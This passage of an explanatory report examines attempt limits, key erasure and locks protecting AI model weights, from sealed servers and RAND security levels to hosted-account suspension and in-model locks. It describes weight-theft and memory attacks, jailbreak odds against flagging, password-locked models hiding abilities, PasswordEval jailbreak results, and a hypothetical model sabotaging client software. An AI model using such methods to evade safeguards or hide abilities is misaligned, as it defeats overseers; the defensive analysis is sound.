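If any of these is false, the shutdown is ineffective, unnecessary or too expensive.

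### A sealed server

Suppose a security company uses a powerful model to find flaws in its clients' software. The clients forbid it to send their code to anyone else, so the model's developer installs a server in the company's building. The server stores the encrypted weights, and a tamper-resistant module inside its sealed case holds the key. Each morning an operator types a six-digit code, which the developer chose at random, and the module unlocks the weights. After ten wrong codes in a row, the module erases the key. The developer keeps its own copy of the weights in a data centre and can supply a new server.

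The closest published design is the "secure weight module" described in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a single tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all of the model's computing. It would connect to the outside only through a minimal interface, mainly for receiving requests and returning answers. Gekker and colleagues expect it to take several years to reach production, partly because the case would have to hold what is effectively a full AI accelerator, which is much more complex than the circuits in the hardware security modules that banks use.

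### Getting in without guessing

Many attackers never need to guess the code. An employee who knows it, or a criminal who has filmed an operator typing it, gets in on the first try. An intruder who breaks into the company's network during working hours finds the model already unlocked.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, identified 38 ways to attack model weights, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) name insiders, compromised suppliers, physical intrusion and several other kinds of attack in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable governments. Their list doesn't include guessing, though they don't claim it is complete.

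The weights are also exposed while the model runs. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that a model in service stays in the accelerator's memory for long periods, so an attacker with access to the hardware can combine many partial readings into a full copy. *Tessera* (2026) reports recovering all the weights of three small models from the memory of a device built for use outside data centres. A limit on failed authentication attempts doesn't affect either attack.

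But a defence can be worthwhile without stopping every attack. The limit stops a burglar who steals the locked server at night and doesn't know the code. It also makes a second factor more useful. If the server required a physical token as well as the code, a burglar who found the token in a drawer would still have to guess the code within the limit.

Stopping attackers who have valid credentials requires other measures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people access to weights only while they need it, requiring several forms of identification, and monitoring how each person uses the access. Unusual activity can reveal a stolen credential even if every login succeeds.

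### Keys too long to guess

A six-digit code needs a limit on wrong guesses, because at one guess a second a burglar could try all million codes in under 12 days. However, the developer could replace the code with a token that holds a random 128-bit key, which nobody could find by guessing. Erasing the model after ten wrong keys would then prevent almost no break-ins. STIG Viewer (2013), which reproduces American military security requirements, lists a similar exception for mobile devices. They must wipe themselves after repeated wrong PINs, but this may be unnecessary if sufficiently strong encryption protects the data.

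Defenders of the shutdown can reply that failed attempts are a sign of intrusion, even when the guesses have no realistic chance of succeeding. *AdaptAuth* treats a run of failures as suspicious, especially if the errors vary and come from an unfamiliar device. A wrong 128-bit key is more suspicious than a wrong PIN because the key comes from a token, so a typing mistake can't explain the error. An intruder who starts with wrong keys might then drill into the module, and erasing the key early would make the drilling pointless.

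Misconfigured software also sends wrong keys. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that an intruder sends the server ten wrong keys, and a 5% chance that a program with an outdated key does so. Five out of six shutdowns would then affect an honest customer. When the evidence is this weak, an alarm is a better response. NVIDIA describes one for model theft, in which the owner stores a decoy model file that sends an alert when an unauthorized user loads it. The owner can then investigate before doing anything drastic.

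The token may need a PIN, in case somebody steals it. The developer can apply the destructive limit to the PIN, so that ten wrong entries destroy the token and leave the model intact. After a mistake, the company would have to replace the token instead of a server.

### Attacks on the counter

An attacker with hardware tools can try to change the count of failed attempts instead of guessing the code within the limit. Restoring an earlier copy of the memory worked on the iPhone 5c, but it wouldn't work on a module that keeps the count inside the same protected chip that checks the code, so the attacker would have to get into the chip.

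A government might manage that. Thiergart and colleagues plan for attacks on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. According to Gekker and colleagues, existing standards for tamper resistance were not written with such attackers in mind, and leading firms estimate that suitable protection will take another 18 months to four years to develop.

The module therefore needs a tamper response as well as a counter. If the sensors run on a battery, an attacker can wait for it to run down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an enclosure that avoids this problem. The device derives its key from the enclosure's physical properties, so cutting into the enclosure while the power is off should make the correct key impossible to derive. While the device is running, the same circuitry checks for tampering and deletes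 the key if it detects any.

Such hardware could probably keep an ordinary burglar from lowering the count, but nobody has publicly shown that it would stop a government that had the server in its own laboratory.

### Copies elsewhere

Erasing the key in one server does not affect a second copy of the model. If the company keeps a spare server with the same passcode in the next room, a burglar can take both and get 20 guesses instead of 10. If it keeps an unencrypted backup of the weights, the burglar doesn't need the passcode.

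Permanent shutdown is easier to accept when the developer keeps a backup that an attacker can't reach. With a copy in its data centre, the company would lose some time after an accidental shutdown, but not the model. The same copy would defeat the purpose of the shutdown if the attacker were a government able to break into the data centre.

A stolen copy is also harmless if it can't run. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using secure hardware to tie licensed weights to a single device, so that nobody can transfer them to another. A burglar who copied the sealed server's disk would have a file that worked only with the module, which would erase its key after ten wrong codes.

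Shutdown cannot protect every copy of a model. If the developer installs the same model at 1,000 companies, each server's shutdown protects only the copy on that server, and an attacker can choose the company with the most careless staff. Gekker and colleagues also warn about distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. A dishonest customer could do this through the normal interface, and erasing the key afterwards would not affect the imitation.

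### Comparing shutdown with a lockout

Even if permanent shutdown does less harm than having no limit, a lockout that only the developer can lift might do less still, and it limits the burglar to the same ten guesses. But nobody can trick the developer's staff into reversing a permanent shutdown, which also removes a key that a laboratory might otherwise extract from the locked module.

Erasing the key after ten wrong guesses protects it from laboratory extraction only if the burglar makes all ten. A burglar who knows about the limit can stop after nine, or make none, and take the server to a laboratory with the key still inside. Only a tamper response or some other trigger can then erase the key.

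Suppose the server has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, a laboratory can extract the key from one locked module in 20, and a stolen model does $100 million of harm. The expected loss from laboratory attacks is $50,000 a year. If half of thieves use up their guesses before turning to a laboratory, erasing the key prevents half of this loss, or $25,000 a year.

The cost rule from the comparison of phone lockouts applies here too. If waiting a week for a new server costs the company $50,000 more than getting a lockout lifted, erasure is worthwhile only if false and malicious triggers happen less than once every two years. That seems achievable with trained operators and a keypad in a locked room. It would be much harder if anyone on the company's network could submit codes.

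Some attackers would be happy to destroy the model. Thiergart and colleagues note that governments have strong incentives both to acquire advanced AI and to prevent rivals from acquiring it. *Provably safe systems* (2023) recommends hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering. It also suggests parts that could disable the hardware itself, but warns that this "risks becoming a denial-of-service vector".

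If the security company were using the model to defend hospitals during a cyberattack, the attackers could benefit from shutting the server down. If each wrongful shutdown cost $5 million more than a lockout, erasure would be worthwhile only if wrongful shutdowns happened less than once in 200 years.

The developer can limit the damage by having the module erase only the key to the weights, not the company's own files. Tenable's *Purge / Wipe Mobile Device*, which reproduces an older government rule, similarly tells organisations to define carefully what a device should wipe, to avoid wiping too much.

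### Equipment that may be captured

The argument is strongest for equipment that an enemy may capture. Suppose an army carries the sealed server in a vehicle and has to abandon it. The army has already lost the use of the server, so a shutdown after capture does it almost no further harm. The enemy has as long as it likes to guess the code or examine the module.

The army could instead erase the key by radio. *MP-6 Media Sanitization*, a copy of a US government control, covers remotely wiping equipment that unauthorized people have obtained, and calls for strong authentication so that outsiders can't send the command. But the enemy may be able to block the radio signal, which an attempt limit inside the server doesn't need.

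False lockouts before capture are still a problem, because soldiers may mistype a code under fire, when they can't wait a week for a replacement. Commanders had the same worry about code locks on nuclear weapons. A longer random code would let the army allow more attempts without giving the enemy a better chance of guessing it, but it would also be easier to mistype.

### Off-switches and dead man's switches

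An attempt limit doesn't stop an AI model that has started to misbehave, although people sometimes imagine a self-destruct mechanism working that way. If the model in the sealed server began to sabotage the company's software, the operators would still enter the correct code every morning, and nothing would trigger the limit. Stopping the model would require an off-switch that a person or a monitoring program triggers in response to the model's behavior.

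*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists "deployment corrections", which concern models already in use, separately from preventing model theft and building tamper-resistant hardware. An off-switch also doesn't have to be permanent. When something goes wrong with a model, Gekker and colleagues suggest measures such as isolating it, revoking access or returning to an earlier version known to be safe. The developer can reverse most of these if the alarm is false.

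A dead man's switch would stop the sealed server unless the developer kept renewing its permission to run. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on safeguards in AI hardware, mention a version for accelerators that would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Unlike an attempt limit, the switch could stop a burglar who made only nine guesses. It would also stop the security company's work if the developer went bankrupt.

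### What developers and governments have proposed

No AI developer, government or standards body appears to have published a rule or proposal for destroying an AI system after failed logins, though one may exist in a patent or a company's internal policy.

The closest official rule is a NIST control for portable devices, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-7(2) Purge Or Wipe Mobile Device*. Under this control, a device wipes chosen information after consecutive failed logons reach a limit set by the organisation using the control. It applies only to devices that one person can carry and that have their own storage and power. A laptop running an AI model could qualify, but a server in a rack would not.

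The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues says that an AI accelerator's response to tampering may include erasing sensitive data, but it sets no limit on failed logins. This omission isn't strong evidence that they rejected such a limit, because the draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and supplements NIST's existing controls instead of replacing them.

Other proposals for AI hardware use tampering as the trigger for shutdown. Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that can permanently disable an accelerator before an attacker gets around its rules or extracts its keys. One of their design goals is to keep false positives rare, since each one could disrupt an honest developer's work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests deleting a key that the chip needs to start up.

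Some researchers use the term "self-destruct" for models that resist harmful retraining. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) aims to make published models harder to adapt for harmful purposes. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) addresses fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards. In both cases the attacker already has the weights, so they don't need to log in.

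## Hosted models and encrypted copies of the weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can stop an attacker by closing their account, which destroys nothing and leaves the model running for everyone else. The attempt counter is also on the developer's servers, where a customer can't roll it back. The main weakness is that one person can open several accounts.

### What a provider counts

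A provider can limit failed logins to a hosted model as any website can, with the same risks that customers lock themselves out by mistake or attackers lock them out on purpose. The limit helps protect passwords that customers choose, but it adds almost no protection for API keys, which are too long to guess.

A provider can also count requests that look like misuse. RAND (2024) set out five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. From the third level up, it recommends watching for requests about dangerous subjects, attempts to "jailbreak" the model (get around its safeguards), and signs that somebody is using the model's answers to copy it. The monitoring system blocks these requests and suspends the account if an attempt is severe.

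Jailbreaking can resemble online password guessing, although a flagged request is not a failed authentication attempt. If each new wording of a forbidden request has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of success within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 100. Suspending accounts after ten flagged requests would limit the attacker to a 9.6% chance on each account. However, unlike a guessed password, which opens one account, a wording that works may work from every account until the developer fixes the flaw. The attacker may also be able to look for such a wording on a downloaded model, where nobody counts the attempts.

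Deciding when to reset this count is also harder. A correct password is good evidence that the earlier mistakes were honest, but a harmless request is weak evidence that the flagged one before it was innocent, since an attacker can alternate between the two. If the provider never clears the count, honest customers will eventually reach the limit. For example, if a filter wrongly flags one request in 1,000, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would get ten false flags in about 50 days.

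The provider could instead count only the flags from the past week. The programmer would average 1.4 flags a week and, if the errors were independent, would have less than a 1 in 400,000 chance of reaching ten in any given week. The errors wouldn't be independent for someone who tests software for security flaws, because much of their ordinary work looks like an attack.

### Suspension, appeals and new accounts

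A provider can ask for more evidence before it bans anyone. Anthropic, which develops Claude, sometimes asks a user for a government photo ID and a live selfie. These checks can fail for innocent reasons, such as a blurry photo or an expired document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users get "multiple attempts", but doesn't give a number. Users who still fail can ask for help through a form.

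Anthropic may ban an account for reasons that include repeated violations of its rules. A banned user can ask the company's safeguards team to investigate. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs*, a privacy policy due to take effect in July 2026 lets some users whose accounts look fraudulent appeal by proving their identity, instead of being banned immediately.

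A banned attacker can try to open another account, which starts with no flags. If each account allows ten flagged requests, ten accounts allow 100, and the chance of a successful jailbreak in the example rises from 9.6% to 63%. Extra servers and restored backups likewise multiply the number of password guesses an attacker gets.

RAND recommends that providers combine data on unusual activity from all users over a given period, so that the providers can notice an attack that uses many fictitious customers.

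Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, because a second convincing passport is much more difficult to get than another email address. This helps only if the provider recognises a banned person who applies again. Anthropic says it uses verification data solely to confirm who people are and to meet its legal and safety obligations, but it does not specify whether this includes comparing new applicants with people it has banned. An attacker might also steal an account whose owner has already passed the check.

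### Identity-checked access to cyber capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI reserve some cyber security capabilities for customers who prove their identity and explain their work. OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic first gave its most capable model to a small group of organisations in April, and announced plans for wider access in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

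Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, now has three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 |
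| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. It prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

The login rules for these programs mainly address stolen credentials, because a thief with a valid API key doesn't need to guess. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment in that week works for another three and a half days on average. From 15 December 2026, this tier will no longer accept API keys and will require a login method that fake login pages can't defeat.

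OpenAI made a similar change in September. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual members now need a passkey (a cryptographic login key) stored in hardware. Members without one return to standard access.

This is a mild form of lockout, because the customer loses only the restricted capabilities. Applicants who fail the checks at either company can also keep using the models they already had. A provider can therefore be much stricter than a phone maker whose devices erase all the owner's photos after too many failed attempts.

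A rejected applicant to Anthropic's program can reapply after seven days. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a verification result, and that retries and appeals depend on the type of verification. In the thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* on OpenAI's community forum, someone who appears to be support staff replied that Trusted Access for Cyber currently allows neither.

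Allowing only one attempt is harsh when a technical fault can cause a failure. If 5% of honest applicants fail this way, a limit of one attempt excludes 500 out of 10,000. A limit of three would exclude one or two if the faults are independent. Extra attempts also help impostors. If a forged document passes 2% of the time, three independent attempts raise its chance of passing to 5.9%. Refusing manual overrides at least prevents an impostor from talking support staff into granting access.

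An organisation can also lock itself out of Anthropic's program by adding too many users. In the two higher tiers, a company that exceeds its user limit on Anthropic's developer platform loses access to the program in every workspace until it is back within the limit. The limit for Red Team Access is 75, so an administrator who adds one more person can interrupt everyone's work.

A much larger lockout happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Techzine reported that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 again by August. A provider can reverse even a complete shutdown of a hosted model because it still has the weights.

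*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British security think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse rejected applicants have. Anthropic now partly answers these questions by listing the evidence that each tier of its program requires, but it can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

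Even a strict identity check can't guarantee that an approved customer will behave well. OpenAI says its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and combines them with other safeguards. It also contractually requires most customers to pay for third-party claims if somebody misuses their approved credentials. This gives customers a reason to protect their credentials but doesn't stop a thief who already has them.

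### Encrypting a copy that leaves the developer

When a developer installs a model on a customer's premises, it can no longer protect the weights by closing an account. It has to build the lock into the copy. The sealed server that the security company uses could work as follows:

1. The developer generates a random 256-bit model key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. Secure hardware in the server holds a different key, called the wrapping key. The developer encrypts the model key so that only the wrapping key can recover it. The encrypted weights and the wrapped model key can then sit on an ordinary disk.
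3. When the server starts, the secure hardware computes a hash of the software and compares it with the hash of the approved version.
4. An operator enters a passcode. The secure hardware adds one to its attempt counter, checks the passcode, and clears the counter if it is correct.
5. If the software and the passcode are both correct, the hardware unwraps the model key and releases it to the protected area where the model runs. The weights are decrypted there.
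6. If the count reaches the limit, the hardware erases the wrapping key. The files on the disk are then useless on that server.

Using two keys makes the system easier to manage. The developer can move the model to new hardware by rewrapping a 32-byte key instead of re-encrypting terabytes of weights. Each server can also have its own wrapping key, so erasing one key doesn't affect the other servers.

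It also lets the developer choose how permanent the erasure is. If the hardware keeps a separate key that proves its identity, the developer can set up a new wrapping key remotely and send the model key again. Recovery might take minutes, but an impostor could try to trick the developer's staff into starting it. If the hardware erases its identity key too, the company has to wait for a new server.

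The attempt counter should count wrong passcodes but not rejected software. The hash of the approved software isn't secret, so an attacker learns nothing useful from repeated rejections, but a developer's mistake could cause many of them. Gekker and colleagues warn that updating a device's built-in software can change the measurements that others use to verify it. If a faulty update made 1,000 servers each fail the check and restart ten times, counting those failures would erase the model at all 1,000 sites.

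As on a phone, the wrapping key must not depend on the passcode alone, because an attacker could then guess the passcode offline. For its second security level, RAND recommends that decryption keys require authentication, and suggests generating them from a password, a separate authentication device, or both. Its example rule for passwords at this level requires at least 60 bits of randomness. A PC that tests 100 billion guesses a second could try every 60-bit password in about 133 days.

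### Weights already in memory

The failed-attempt counter can't stop an intruder who takes over the server after the operator has unlocked it. Erasing the wrapping key at that point would not stop the model, because the decrypted weights would still be in memory. The response also has to stop the model and overwrite the weights. Overwriting 80 GB at 3 TB a second would take only about 27 milliseconds. Detecting the intruder is harder, because there are no wrong passcodes to count.

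Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep the intruder out of the memory. At RAND's fourth security level, the key that encrypts the weights is generated inside this environment and never leaves it. Only software that the developer has audited and signed can run there, and it may output nothing except the model's answers.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but considered it unready for production in 2024, when the versions for AI accelerators lacked protection against physical attacks. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues wrote that chip makers and cloud companies offered the technology, but that a substantial gap remained between demonstrations and working systems.

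### Limits on authorised users

Counting failed attempts also doesn't detect employees who log in correctly and copy the weights. To limit this copying, RAND suggests restricting how much data can leave the server. In one of its examples, each approved researcher has a quota of 1 GB of output a month, and at most 50 such accounts are allowed. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to copy a 1 TB model.

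Copying 1 TB would take 20 months if all 50 researchers worked together or one intruder controlled all 50 accounts. RAND warns that a thief may need much less than the full file, because compressed weights can still work well. It advises designers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, which would reduce the 20 months to two.

At the fourth level, RAND therefore adds a limit on total output across all connections, for example 5% of the size of the weights per year. The hardware would enforce it, perhaps through cables that can't carry data any faster. Copying a tenth of the weights would then take two years, however many accounts the intruder controlled. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would be extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

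RAND's recommendations cover failed logins indirectly. The first security level includes software that reports lockouts and suspicious login attempts, and the third requires the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for government contractors that includes limiting failed logins. These rules protect people's accounts and don't require a system to erase anything. RAND doesn't propose an attempt limit on the key that decrypts the weights.

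The fifth level comes closest to permanent shutdown. It requires an "irrecoverable key policy", meaning nobody can recover the data if the password or security key is lost. A developer that follows this policy already accepts that a forgotten password can destroy a copy of the model. Erasing the key after ten wrong passwords would do little extra harm if someone forgot the password, but it would let a saboteur quickly cause the same loss.

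### The secure weight module

RAND's fifth level also calls for devices that resemble hardware security modules but can run an AI model. Gekker and colleagues develop this idea in their proposed secure weight module. Whereas the secure hardware in the security company's server would release a key to an AI accelerator, the module would have the accelerator inside its tamper-resistant case, so the decrypted weights would never have to leave the case.

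The module would divide its memory into a store for the weights, which the developer could write only once, and a separate area for requests and answers. Fixed connections between the two would prevent weight data from leaking into the area for requests and answers. The accelerator would support only the operations needed to run a model, with no general-purpose commands that an intruder could use to copy the weights. An independent monitor would check that the accelerator performed only those operations.

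Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10%, but nobody has built the module. They propose erasing keys in response to tampering but don't mention a limit on failed logins.

A designer could add a lockout, but an approved customer could still train an imitation on the model's answers. Gekker and colleagues therefore also propose giving less detailed answers, adding small random errors to them, and looking for suspicious patterns of requests.

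### Tessera and equipment in the field

*Tessera* describes a way to protect models on smaller devices outside data centres, such as the computers in autonomous vehicles and medical equipment. In many of these devices, the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory, so a researcher with full administrative control was able to recover the weights without exploiting a software flaw.

In the proposed design, the shared memory contains only encrypted weights. A small circuit decrypts them 64 bytes at a time on their way to the accelerator's own memory, which the main processor can't read. The circuit prepares the numbers needed for decryption while it waits for each piece to arrive, so decryption adds almost no delay.

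*Tessera* estimates that the design would slow memory only slightly, to 98.4% of its maximum speed. The researcher measured decryption and memory delays on three existing machines, using ordinary software in place of the proposed circuit. On the slowest machine, preparing the decryption took 16.8 nanoseconds and fetching the data took 43.2, so the preparation would finish before the data arrived. The 98.4% figure comes from a simplified model, and nobody has manufactured the chip.

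The model key is wrapped so that it works only on one device and with one approved developer's software. If either is wrong, the device doesn't load the model. It doesn't count these failures, and counting them would serve little purpose, because an attacker can't realistically guess the device's 2,048-bit private key.

Copied files can't be used elsewhere, but the design has no operator login, so a thief who takes the whole device, with its approved software, may be able to run the model normally. A passcode with an attempt limit would address this gap, which matters most for equipment that an enemy may capture.

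The counter would have to be inside the device's secure enclave, the protected part of the chip that unwraps the model key. When the count reached the limit, the device would have to destroy the private key used for unwrapping. Deleting the wrapped model key would not be enough, because it passes through an operating system that the design doesn't trust, and a thief could have saved a copy. In Tessera the private key is permanently set in tiny fuses on the chip, so a designer would need a way to ruin those fuses or use an erasable key instead.

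Capturing more devices gives an enemy more guesses. Suppose each device has a random six-digit passcode and allows ten attempts. The chance of unlocking one captured device is 1 in 100,000, but the chance of unlocking at least one of 500 is about 1 in 200. If every device contains the same model, unlocking one is enough to get it. If all 500 devices had the same passcode, the enemy would have about the same chance of a first success, but could then unlock every device that still had attempts left.

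Tessera assumes that attackers can read or freeze the memory chips, but not that they can open the main chip or disrupt it with electrical faults. An enemy with a good laboratory might use those attacks to get around the passcode. Protecting a captured device against them would require additional defences, such as an enclosure that responds to tampering.

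## Locks and self-destruct mechanisms built into the model

Encryption protects model weights only until someone decrypts them. Some researchers have therefore tried to build the lock into the weights themselves, so that a stolen or published copy stays at least partly unusable.

A file of weights can't record failed attempts, because running a model reads the weights without changing them. A developer could supply a program that writes a count into the file, but whoever holds the file can use a different program or start again from a spare copy. A language model's input includes the conversation so far, so a developer could instruct it to stop answering after three wrong passwords. But a new conversation starts without that record, and many copies of the model can run separate conversations at once.

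An attempt limit therefore needs a counter outside the weights, on a server or in secure hardware. Without one, all guessing is offline, and the lock has to withstand unlimited attempts. It also has to withstand fine-tuning, because anyone who holds the weights can retrain them.

### Passwords in the prompt

The simplest lock of this kind is a password that the user types as part of the request. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built models with this lock to test whether fine-tuning would bring out abilities the researchers had hidden. This matters for safety testing because, when a model fails at a dangerous task, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the ability or merely isn't showing it.

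The researchers built each training set from the answers of a strong model and a much weaker one, using the strong model's answers only when the prompt contained the password. They then fine-tuned a capable model on these examples. A programming model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, learned to write code as badly as a model with 1 billion parameters unless it received the password. The other main tasks were mathematics, finding errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

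On most of the tasks, fine-tuning the locked model on a few good examples recovered most of the hidden ability without the password. It could even restore abilities that the researchers had locked with a different password. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good examples, which may be unavailable for abilities beyond what people can demonstrate.

This is encouraging for testers, who want to find hidden abilities, but it makes a password in the prompt a poor lock for published weights. The lock would be harder to remove on a hosted model, where the provider controls any retraining, but the provider's login system could then check the password before the request reaches the model. A login system can also count failed attempts, whereas a password-locked model gives a worse answer when the password is missing, and nothing marks that answer as a failed attempt.

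#### Telling a model the rule

A developer can also skip the training and put the password rule in the model's instructions. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models obey such a rule. Its benchmark, PasswordEval, has 500 scenarios. In each, the instructions contain a password and confidential information, and tell the model to reveal the information only to a user who gives the password.

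The researchers sent each model one request with the right password and one with a wrong password or none. An answer to the first request passed if it contained the information and didn't repeat the password. An answer to the second passed if it contained neither the information nor the password. They repeated the test with a standard jailbreak text added to the requests. The table shows how often some of the models passed.

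| Model | Right password | Wrong or no password | Wrong or no password, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 58.4% | 99.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.4% | 100% | 100% |
| o3 | 90.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.8% | 100% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.4% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o looks secure here, but it gave the correct answer only 37.8% of the time when a request combined the jailbreak text with the right password. Sam and colleagues suspect that such models learned in training to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, regardless of the password.

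These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. But even a perfect score on 500 requests is weak evidence that a lock works. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6%, which would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 45% chance of getting the information. An ordinary program that compares two passwords doesn't make this kind of mistake.

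Refusing the right password is also a problem. GPT-4o failed to answer correctly 16.6% of the time. If three failures in a row triggered a lockout and failures were independent, about 1 login in 220 would end in a lockout even if nobody mistyped. For an ordinary verifier whose users mistype 5% of the time, the rate would be 1 in 8,000.

Letting models reason at length before answering didn't generally help, and the written reasoning often contained the confidential information. In a harder version, the user had to give two to ten passwords in the right order over successive messages, and models generally did worse as the number of passwords grew.

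A safer design is to have an ordinary program check the password, count the failures, and pass the confidential information to the model only after the correct password is entered, because a model can't reveal information it hasn't received. This doesn't work for a dangerous skill, which is already in the model's weights.

### Keys that restore missing or rearranged parts

A model's owner can distribute weights that don't work properly until someone with a key repairs or rearranges them, instead of training the model to recognise a password.

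#### Removing the most important weights

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, propose a lock called AdaLoc, which works as follows:

1. In each layer of the network, the owner ranks the neurons by the total size of their weights, ignoring plus and minus signs.
2. The owner saves the weights of the top 5% of neurons. These saved values are the key.
3. The owner sets those weights to zero in the copy for distribution.
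4. An authorised machine writes the saved values back and runs the model.

The method needs no retraining. It works because a small share of the weights has most of the influence on the output, and because the damage compounds from layer to layer. The researchers derive an upper limit on how much the model's output can vary. A model whose output hardly varies gives nearly the same answer to every question. Under simplifying assumptions, removing the largest 5% of weights in each of L layers multiplies the main part of this limit by 0.95ᴸ or less. With 50 layers, at most 8% of that part remains.

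AdaLoc is mainly meant to keep the lock working while the model changes. Owners often fine-tune a model for new tasks, which can undo similar earlier locks. With AdaLoc, the owner updates only the weights in the key, so the distributed copy stays the same and authorised users need only a new key.

In one experiment, an image-recognition model adapted to a task with 100 categories scored 88.9% with the key and 1.0% without it, no better than random guessing. With three earlier locks, unauthorised users still scored between 76% and 87% after the same adaptation. Restricting updates to the key sometimes reduces accuracy somewhat for authorised users. One language model scored 66.2% at classifying tweets, compared with 74.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

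Retraining can partly restore the locked copy's accuracy. The researchers simulated an attacker who retrained it with a fifth of the relevant data, and accuracy rose to at most 28% on tasks with ten categories and 6% on the task with 100. The models tested classify images or short texts and are tiny compared with the leading language models, so the results may not carry over to those.

The key for a 1 TB model would be about 50 GB, which nobody could type or guess. As with other long keys, an attempt limit should go on the passcode of the secure hardware that stores it. Encrypting the whole file would allow the same arrangement with a 32-byte key, and would hide all of the weights instead of 5%. AdaLoc's advantage is that updates are much smaller.

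#### A key inside the accelerator

*LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock with a much shorter key, which stays in the AI accelerator. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, and each block contains a layer of thousands of neurons. The owner chooses the neurons in one block that most affect the model's output, then changes the weights so that the next calculation is correct only if the outputs of these neurons arrive in a secret order. A small circuit in the accelerator uses the key to put them in that order. Without the key, they arrive in the wrong order and the model produces useless answers.

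A few neurons normally matter far more than the rest, so an attacker who recovered only their positions could restore most of the model's performance. LLA therefore mixes the outputs together before reordering them, which makes the parts of the key about equally important.

The circuit reorders the outputs in groups of 16. Each group has 16! possible orders, or about 21 trillion, and the circuit can produce any of them with 56 switches, each controlled by one bit of the key. This takes 3.5 bits per protected neuron, so protecting 2,048 neurons in 128 groups requires a 7,168-bit key. Trying every key is infeasible. The lock adds less than 0.1% to the model's arithmetic.

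The researchers tested LLA on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Random wrong keys made the models unusable in every configuration, while with an earlier lock they usually caused only a slight loss of performance. The researchers also tried to work out the key by optimisation, and placed up to 86% of the neurons correctly when the lock protected 256 of them, but no more than 38% when it protected 8,192. Each attempt ran for at most two hours on a single workstation, so the results are weak evidence of what a government or a large company could do.

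Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lock works less well on very small models, and that someone with enough computing power might train a replacement for the locked block. They also assume that nobody can read the key out of the chip. The chip itself serves as the licence, so the user doesn't enter a password, and a thief who steals an activated accelerator along with the model doesn't need to guess one.

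#### One file with public and private abilities

AdaLoc and LLA make the whole model useless without a key. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes publishing a "tiered language model", which anyone can use but which has extra abilities for people with a key. The key is a list of swaps between parts of one layer and matching parts of another. Applying these swaps rearranges about 5% of the parameters without changing their values.

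Rearranging an ordinary model would ruin it, so the developer has to train the model to work in both arrangements from the beginning:

1. During the original training, the model learns from public text in both its normal arrangement and its rearranged one. Only the rearranged version adjusts the 5% of parameters that the key moves, so the normal version learns to depend less on them.
2. The developer then fine-tunes the rearranged version on private data. This changes only the 5%, with a penalty for any change in how the public version behaves.

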